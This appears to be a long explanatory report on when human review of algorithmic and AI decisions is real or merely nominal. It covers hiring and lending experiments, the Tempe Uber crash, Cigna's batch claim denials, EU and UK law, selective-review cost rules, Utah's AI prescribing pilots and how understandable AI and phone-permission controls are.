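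Finally, 1,411 professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and earned more if the person they chose did well. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

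The warning made no measurable difference to how far people followed the advice. The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and they followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. In a later questionnaire, they rated the two as equally fair. Their self-reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they had followed it, so an organisation can't judge its reviewers' independence by asking them.

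Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI eliminated the gender gap. The generic AI increased discrimination against Italians and shifted choices towards men, most clearly among male professionals, who went from favouring women to favouring men. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians, because they overrode its advice partly to suit their own preferences.

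The professionals gained nothing by overriding the AI. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 units on each loan of 100, about the same as bankers without AI. They would have got back 120 by always following its advice, or 115 by following the fair AI's. The fair AI's return may be lower because it ignored gender and nationality, but the researchers did not test the models on separate data, so both may look more accurate than they were.

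Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a system's advice, rather than automation bias. An employer could have correctly cited their frequent overrides as proof of independent judgement, but that judgement didn't stop the discrimination.

The experiment was artificial because the professionals chose between strangers on the basis of six facts, could not ask questions, and did not have to justify their choices to a manager or a court. But follow-up interviews with 13 of them suggest that a real workplace might not be better. They saw their role as representing their employer, generally put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone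 can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim well, but whether oversight perpetuates discrimination depends on the reviewers' own preferences.

### Green and Elish on who benefits

Green examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for some form of human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, and that they do harm by creating a "false sense of security". An agency can promise that a person will check the results, and so adopt an unreliable algorithm that it would otherwise struggle to defend.

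In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people, as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some. The judge's discretion reassured the court, but it didn't show whether the tool was good enough to use.

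Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people who were better than an AI system at a task improved on its results, and Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors. But the argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on reviewers being incompetent. Excellent reviewers could make a surveillance system more accurate, which would make it harder for critics to argue that the police shouldn't have it at all.

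Nominal review can also determine who takes the blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure despite having little control over the system. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Airbus already knew the sensors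 could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft.

Elish argues that the operators made their mistakes in a situation other people had shaped, and that those people received less of the blame. Operators don't always get most of the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became widely known, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

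Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief said the software hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". The companies that produced the system also blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

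### What would go with the person

The best reply to Green and Elish is that, even when human review is only cover, removing the reviewer and letting the system decide could leave people with no one to appeal to and no one who has to answer for the decision. If the benefits office dismissed its caseworkers, the city's managers would not automatically take on the responsibility, since they could blame the model or the company that sold it.

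Green accepts much of this and says that simply removing human oversight is "certainly not" the answer. Elish also thinks it's reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

But the reply holds only for reviewers who can change the outcome. A claimant gains nothing by appealing to someone who has to confirm the score, and blaming that person gives the managers no reason to fix the system. An office with few staff might do better to let software handle the simple approvals and give its caseworkers a full hour for each appeal. Green would also require agencies to show that the proposed form of review works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

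### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, which made her a human on the loop.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour (about 17 metres a second). The board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

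It also found that Uber had contributed by not assessing the risks adequately. The EDPS adds that Uber's system did too little to make sure operators paid attention. At the board's final meeting, investigators described an "inadequate safety culture" in Uber's self-driving division, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off while Uber's software was driving. That software wasn't programmed to recognise and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk, Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that Uber's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

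These findings come from a safety investigator, which doesn't decide guilt. The criminal case concerned only the operator. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". In 2019, prosecutors announced they had found no basis for charging the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber told reporters that it valued the thoroughness of the NTSB's investigation and had improved its safety programme since the crash.

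The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone, because nobody forced her to look at her phone. But Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that mostly drove itself. Decades of research had shown that people do this badly, so the company could have predicted that some operator would eventually look away.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

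The operator in Tempe failed to do a job that required constant attention, whereas the American health insurer Cigna is accused of organising the work so that reviewers hardly had to look at anything. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that the company accepted for that diagnosis. Where the two didn't match, they reported, company doctors signed the refusals, often in batches and without opening the patients' files. The investigation was based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

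According to the investigation, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the check happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that patients and doctors could resubmit a claim or appeal. But patients could still face a bill, and many people never appeal.

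Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had broken its duty under state law to investigate claims properly. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Any particular refusal could still be right, even with an average review time of 1.2 seconds. If the codes are enough to decide a claim, a doctor has nothing to add, and Cigna could simply tell patients that software refused it. If the refusal requires medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is far too short. Either way, the patient learns nothing useful from the doctor's signature about how carefully someone considered the claim.

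### How the law tells real review from nominal review

European data protection law gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent, and these come with safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. But if a human took part in the decision, Article 22 may not apply. A claimant whose file an official merely rubber-stamped could therefore have fewer rights than one whose case was decided entirely by software.

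Green notes that European and British data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated if human reviewers routinely agree with the system. Under the authorities' guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against all the other relevant information.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only calculated scores and banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier read this to mean that the score's actual influence matters, even when the person responsible has real power to decide differently. Under that test, the invented benefits office would probably have trouble defending its payment holds, which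 start before any caseworker sees the file.

The UK has written a similar idea into its own version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts. It also allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations can therefore take most decisions without meaningful human involvement, but the people affected are then entitled to safeguards, including an explanation and human intervention.

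Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to override or stop it. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

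Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A reviewer who has all three could still be ineffective if a quota leaves no time to use them. The courts may have to decide whether "support" includes enough time.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that regulators can enforce the duty concerning automation bias. The duty falls on the provider, which might think a warning in the manual satisfies it, while the deployer controls causes of the bias such as workload and training. They argue that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing shouldn't be enough, and that deployers should share the duty for the causes they control.

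Proving a breach would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. A reviewer who approved a wrong refusal might have trusted the system too much, or read the whole file and made an honest mistake. To tell which, an investigator would usually need many decisions by the same reviewer, or an experiment that recreated the working conditions, which would be slow and expensive.

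Often there is also no agreed right answer to compare with the reviewer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises to meet the four-fifths rule. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the rule's 80% threshold, and the reviewer accepts the result. The reviewer may have deferred to the system, or may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one person in such a small group wasn't unfair. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

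They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information that reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Although these records can't reveal a reviewer's thoughts, they can show that the reviewer had no time to consider a file. A rule about working conditions, such as a minimum time per file, would probably be easier to enforce than a duty to make people aware of a bias.

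Some systems may escape the duty altogether because their provider judges that they aren't high-risk. A provider can reach that conclusion if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias could make that description wrong in practice. A company that satisfies Article 14 may also still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, since the two laws apply different tests.

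### Signs of nominal review

The most obvious statistic, how often reviewers override the system, is easy to misread. If a system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a perfect reviewer will override only 1 per cent. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode constantly and still let discrimination through. Other signs are more informative, though any one of them may have an innocent explanation:

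- The number of cases divided by the reviewers' working hours leaves too little time to read a file.
- Reviewers see only the system's output and the data it used, and can't ask the person affected for more.
- Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires a written justification or a manager's approval.
- Managers count how many files reviewers close but not how many they get wrong.
- The decision takes effect before the reviewer sees it, as with the payment holds in the benefits office.
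- The organisation can't say what the reviewer considered in a particular case, or give examples of reviewers changing the result.
- An appeal goes to someone who has the same information and no more power than the first reviewer.
- After a serious mistake, the organisation disciplines the reviewer but keeps the same system, screen and quota.

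## How can human review be designed to catch errors?

Most signs that human review is nominal come from choices managers could make differently. The most basic choice is which cases a person reviews, because a reviewer who has to look at everything has little time for the cases that need it.

### Which cases should reach a person?

In selective review, the system decides routine cases by itself and sends the rest to a person. A case should go to a person when the expected loss from automatic action exceeds the expected loss from a human decision plus the cost of the review:

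m × L > h × L + r

Here L is the cost of an error, m is the model's chance of getting this case wrong, h is the reviewer's chance of getting it wrong, and r is the cost of the review.

Suppose an error costs $500 (L), a review costs $10 (r), and reviewers get 3 per cent of cases wrong (h). Sending a case to a person then has an expected cost of $25, which is $15 for errors plus $10 for the review. If the model has an 8 per cent chance of error, automatic action has an expected cost of $40, so the case goes to a person. At 4 per cent, the expected cost is $20, so the system acts automatically. The break-even chance of model error is h + r/L, which is 5 per cent here. Developers could use the same rule to choose which of an AI agent's actions need an approval prompt.

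The result depends on whose losses the organisation counts. A wrongly stopped payment might cost a family $500 but the city only $100 in staff time to correct. If the city counts only its own $100, the break-even point rises to 13 per cent, and the model decides the 8 per cent case.

The reviewers' error rate must also be measured on the cases they would actually receive, because cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. If reviewers get 7 per cent of the referred cases wrong, the break-even point is 9 per cent, and the model should keep the 8 per cent case after all. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident, but an office would have to check whether that holds for its own files.

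### When the model's confidence is wrong

An office usually has only the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If that estimate is too low, the case never reaches a reviewer, and nobody learns that the model was wrong.

An estimate can be right on average and still fail in this way. For example, a model might report a 4 per cent chance of error on each of 1,000 claims and get 40 of them wrong, so the estimate looks perfect. But 900 of the claims may come from people with one employer and have an error rate of 2 per cent, while the other 100 come from people with two employers and have an error rate of 22 per cent. Each claim in the smaller group has an expected loss of $110 if the model decides and $25 if a person does. If the office trusts the estimate and lets the model decide those 100 claims, it can expect to lose $8,500 more than if a person decided them.

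The EDPS points out that a system can detect high uncertainty and still carry on because nobody built a way for it to hand control to a person. It recommends that a welfare system alert a person whenever, for example, someone's declared income conflicts with income records. A rule like this works even if the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

The office can also send reviewers a random sample of the cases that the model would normally decide. Reviewing 200 of the 1,000 claims would cost $2,000. The sample would include about 20 claims from people with two employers, with four or five errors among them, and about four errors among the other 180. That difference in error rates is enough to make someone look more closely at claims from people with two employers.

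*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more formal method called conformal prediction. The model gives a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, of containing the correct one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks this has made the combined decisions of the person and the model more accurate. However, the guarantee is an average over cases like those used to set up the method, so it could still fail for people with two employers.

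### Do explanations help reviewers?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people catch more of an AI system's mistakes when it explains its answers. In experiments with 1,626 people, an AI about as accurate as the participants helped them judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test.

Showing people the AI's answer and its confidence worked well. On the beer reviews, they reached 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people alone. Adding an explanation brought no significant gain. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and on two of the three tasks they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The exception was the book reviews, where most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.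 On the beer and book reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations written by experts. These did not significantly improve the results, so better wording is probably not the solution.

Those experiments used older systems and online workers. A current language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so reviewers have even less reason to treat an explanation as proof. In the 2026 experiments by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw a language model's answers with reasons caught fewer of its errors than raters who worked alone.

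Evidence that a reviewer can check seems more useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model listed its sources. Users had to work out for themselves how the sources supported the answer. In the Google DeepMind study, raters were most useful when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict.

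The effort that checking takes may explain much of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. It also cites work in which people verified an AI's data analysis better when they could see and edit its separate steps and assumptions. So a caseworker would probably benefit more from seeing the two conflicting payslip entries side by side than from reading a paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious.

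### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The order in which reviewers see information also matters. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the file may notice mainly the facts that fit the score. One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a recommendation.

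Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

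| Share who found the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an immediate explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with a forcing design | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that forcing also reduced accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain.

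The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a short wait. People tended to dislike and distrust the designs that protected them best. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer also takes time, and staff who resent this step may enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's. An office might therefore require it only where errors are especially harmful, and on a random sample of other files. The office could also use these first answers to measure how often reviewers and the model agree independently.

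### Time, power and four conditions

Review time should depend on what a mistake would cost, rather than follow a single quota for all files. Suppose a caseworker who costs the city $40 an hour makes errors in 3 per cent of 15-minute reviews but only 1 per cent of hour-long reviews, which leave time to phone an employer. If an error costs $500, the short review is cheaper, at $25 per file against $45, counting both the caseworker's time and the expected cost of errors. If the error could lead to an eviction that costs $5,000, the full hour is cheaper, at $90 against $160.

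Time is of little use to a reviewer who can't change the result. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective only if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | In the benefits office | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The caseworker can release a payment, and the release takes effect | Overrides that managers routinely ignore |
| Epistemic access (relevant knowledge) | The caseworker knows enough about the claimant, the model and the effects of each choice | Time pressure, or a screen that shows only a score |
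| Self-control | The caseworker can stay attentive and act on a decision | Exhaustion or monotonous work |
| Fitting intentions | The caseworker wants to protect claimants from wrong decisions | A second role with conflicting goals |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to give the reviewer influence, such as a broken stop button. The EDPS gives a similar example from 2020, when the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

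A lack of power may also affect how well reviewers understand a case. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and less causally connected to a crash.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, relevant knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. By the same reasoning, a person who lacks any of these is not responsible, so investigators can use these conditions to recognise one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Fitting intentions are a separate condition because a responsible person can still want the wrong thing. For example, a hiring manager who also has to check the system for unfairness may hesitate to invite extra candidates who look weaker on paper.

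Reviewers may pay more attention if they expect to justify their decisions. Requiring reasons only for overrides could discourage them, so an office could ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that reviewers could be more likely to have good intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying.

The four conditions are a useful checklist, but they come from philosophical and legal argument and psychological research, not from a trial of the whole list. They also don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Göndöcs and colleagues identified 24 factors that influence how well people and AI work together, many of which affect one another. A design that works in one office may fail in another, so an organisation needs evidence from its own cases before it relaxes review.

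### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the system chooses from approved creams and gels. Some patient facts, such as pregnancy or severe acne, are "hard stops" that must block the prescription or send the patient to a clinician.

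Doctors check every prescription at first and fewer later. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's AI office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
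| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a doctor checks its decisions daily | Doctors check the AI's decisions weekly |
| 3 | Doctors check a sample every week | Doctors check at least 10% every month, and every reported harm or disagreement |

The differences matter because a mistake could go uncorrected for a day under one description and a week under the other. The binding document is the safety protocol attached to the company's agreement with the state.

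The state says a pilot can apply to leave the first stage only after doctors and the AI have agreed in at least 95 per cent of cases, with no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hundred patients would be too few, because if doctors agreed with the AI on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as low as about 89 per cent.

Agreement is also weak evidence if the doctors saw the AI's choice first. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases, but automation bias could also produce a high figure. In the first stage, the two doctors should each choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice or each other's. Comparing their choices would show how much disagreement is normal. Someone should also judge how serious each disagreement is, since a slightly different cream matters much less than a drug that is unsafe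 in pregnancy.

The number of patients is a poor measure of how reliably the system catches hard stops, because most patients may not have one. If only ten of the first 100 do and the system catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three. To show that the rate is no more than about 1 per cent, the system would have to catch the hard stops in 300 such patients in a row. The company could reach that number sooner by adding simulated patients with hard stops, much as planted errors are used to test reviewers.

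In the second stage, doctors can no longer stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. Before the pilot moves to sampling, the state should want to know how patients fared as well as whether doctors agreed with the prescriptions. Acne creams often take weeks to work, so 500 patients who all joined in the same fortnight would not provide enough evidence of this. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, which could supply it.

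The results should also be good for each important group of patients and drugs. Utah made this correction in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines.

A small sample can miss rare errors in the third stage. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous, a random 10 per cent sample has only a 41 per cent chance of including any of them. Doctors should therefore check all the riskier prescriptions as well as the random sample.

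Utah asks for stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm. Legion Health's pilot uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews in advance, and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. This fits the rule for selective review that more harmful errors justify more checking.

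Critics object to the staged approach. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals. In May, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned the state that human review was becoming "episodic rather than continuous".

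Continuous review isn't necessarily safer than occasional review, because reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. But occasional review is safe only if it can detect a problem and the state then tightens oversight. Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full human review. It would make sense to return to full review whenever the company changes the model too, since the earlier agreement rates would apply to the old model.

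## What makes a control understandable to someone without technical training?

The doctors in Utah's pilots have the training to notice when the software makes a bad choice. Most people who deal with AI lack that training and have to rely on settings, buttons and short notices. A person understands such a control if they can find it, predict what it will do, operate it, see whether it worked, and undo it.

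Asking people whether a control is clear isn't enough, because they can say yes and be wrong. Suppose a benefits office adds a chat assistant to its website that remembers what claimants tell it. A claimant who has mentioned a divorce switches the memory off and assumes the assistant has forgotten the divorce. But the switch only stops the assistant from saving anything new. The claimant found and used the switch easily but misunderstood its effect, and nothing on the screen revealed the mistake.

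### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gaps that make machines hard to use. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) calls them the gulf of execution, between what a person wants and the commands a machine accepts, and the gulf of evaluation, between what the machine does and what the person can tell about it. The Bactra Review of Norman's book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* illustrates both with a video recorder. An owner who can't work out how to record channel 4 at 8 pm on Thursday faces the gulf of execution. If the recorder is going to record channel 5 on Wednesday instead and doesn't show it, the owner faces the gulf of evaluation.

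Designers can narrow the first gap by matching commands to the way people think about their goals, and the second by showing the machine's state in a form people can easily interpret. Hutchins and colleagues examine direct manipulation as one way to do both. The user works on a visible object, and each action has an immediate, visible effect and is easy to reverse. The benefits assistant could show a list of saved facts with a delete button beside each. A claimant who deleted "getting divorced" would see it disappear and could restore it if they had deleted it by mistake.

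Typing "forget my divorce" into the chat is easier, but the claimant then sees only the assistant's reply, which could be "Done" even if the record remained. A list can also mislead if the item disappears from the screen but stays on the company's server, so someone has to check that the display matches what the system does.

Some actions can't really be undone. A phone user can withdraw an app's access to their contacts but can't take back the contacts it has already copied. People need to know this before they agree.

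### Why short words are not enough

The four principles of ISO 24495-1, an international standard for plain language published in 2023, are that information should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable. *What is the ISO Plain Language Standard?* explains that a text is plain if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it, which depends on structure and design as well as wording. Only 7 per cent of the standard's roughly 485 ideas concern the choice of words, according to the International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard*. Under ISO 24495-1, a simply worded memory setting at the bottom of a long privacy policy isn't in plain language, because few users would find it.

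The standard offers guidance, and organisations can't yet be certified under it. It covers documents, and ISO (2023) states that it doesn't apply to every type of communication. Unlike a document, a control must also let the user see whether it worked and undo its effect.

A permission request can use simple words and still leave out something important. On Android phones, the request "Allow Snapchat to make and manage phone calls" contains no technical terms, but the same permission also let the app read the phone's unique ID number, which can help a company track the phone's owner. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, found that 76.5 per cent of the people they asked about this permission did not know that it gave access to the ID number.

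People also read too much into familiar words. In the same survey, 37.3 per cent thought that permission to take pictures let an app look at pictures already on the phone. *User Understanding of Privacy Permissions in Mobile Augmented Reality* (2025) describes people who knew what "location" meant but thought a measuring app would need the phone's location to measure a length.

### One setting in three versions

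Suppose the benefits assistant's memory setting originally reads "Allow persistent cross-session memory access". A designer might rewrite it in any of three ways:

- **Version 1:** "Remember me."
- **Version 2:** "Remember what I say and use it in later chats."
- **Version 3:** "Remember what I say and use it in later chats. The assistant keeps this for 12 months and never saves bank details. Turning this off stops new saving. To erase what it has already saved, press Delete memories."

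| Wording | Effect | Duration | Exceptions | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clear only to readers who know what a "session" is | "Persistent" suggests a long time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Version 1 | Unclear, since many websites use these words for staying logged in | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Version 2 | Clear | Longer than this chat, with no end date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
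| Version 3 | Clear | 12 months | Bank details | Switching off and erasing are separate steps |

Version 1 is the shortest and probably the worst, because a claimant could switch it on just to avoid typing a password. Version 2 would work well as a label beside the switch, with the rest of version 3 underneath. Only version 3 would have prevented the mistake about the divorce.

Even version 3 could mislead claimants, for example if caseworkers can read the saved facts. The designer can't tell which details matter without asking users. Shen and colleagues tested six kinds of extra information about permission requests on 1,200 people. Participants found it most helpful to know whether the app would use their data when they weren't using the app, and least helpful to know how many other users had agreed. A sensible first question for claimants is whether they want to know when the assistant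 uses its memory and who else can see that memory.

The designer also has to know exactly what the setting does, because a clear but wrong description will mislead people more than an obscure one. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) found that even app developers were confused about the scope of some permissions.

### What phone users noticed and understood

Researchers have studied phone permissions for longer than AI settings. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install apps in a laboratory. At that time, just before installation, Android listed everything an app could access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel.

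About 17 per cent of people in each study looked at the list. In the laboratory study, four of 24 people looked at it, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. In the online study, each person answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3 per cent got all three right.

That last figure understates what people knew, because an answer counted as correct only if the person chose every right option and no wrong ones. Only 21 per cent of individual answers met that standard, but 53 per cent included at least one right option. Five of the 25 people in the laboratory study could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this careful minority might protect others by writing reviews, which most people read. But when Shen and colleagues later checked the 1,000 most helpful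 reviews of a popular game, only 14 related to permissions.

In 2015 Android began asking for each permission while the person was using the app. This gave people more context, but it also led some to misunderstand apps built for earlier versions of Android, which still received every permission at installation. Of 180 Android users whom Shen and colleagues surveyed, 38.3 per cent wrongly expected such an app to ask again later. Someone who believed that might accept the whole list, thinking they could still refuse individual permissions later. Google has since restricted these older apps, so the problem is smaller now, but a similar one could arise whenever a company changes how a familiar control works.

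People also struggled with the newer permission requests. Shen and colleagues asked 359 Android and iPhone users four questions each about what permissions allowed, and only 6.1 per cent answered all four correctly. This measure is also strict, since someone with a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right would get all four right only about 6 per cent of the time.

Better wording seems to help people understand a control. After Apple added a button that allowed location access only while the app was in use, 83 per cent of iPhone users understood that "Always allow" included access in the background. In a 2013 study, before phones showed this choice, only 17 per cent knew that apps in the background could have the same access as the app on the screen. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, seeing the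 two buttons together probably helped people understand a distinction that neither button would have made clear alone.

### Repeated warnings

A clear warning doesn't help someone who no longer reads warnings. People can stop reading them through habituation, the gradual fading of a response to something that happens repeatedly. Of the ten laboratory participants who knew about Android's permission list but didn't look at it, three said unprompted that they used to read it. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many of them did.

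It is fairly reasonable to skip a warning that appears almost every time. Felt and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of apps triggered one. Suppose two apps in every 100 are harmful, and both are among the 90 with a warning. An app with a warning then has a 2.2 per cent chance of being harmful, compared with 2 per cent for any app, so the user learns almost nothing from the warning. If only ten apps had a warning, including both harmful ones, the chance would be 20 per cent, and the warning would be worth reading.

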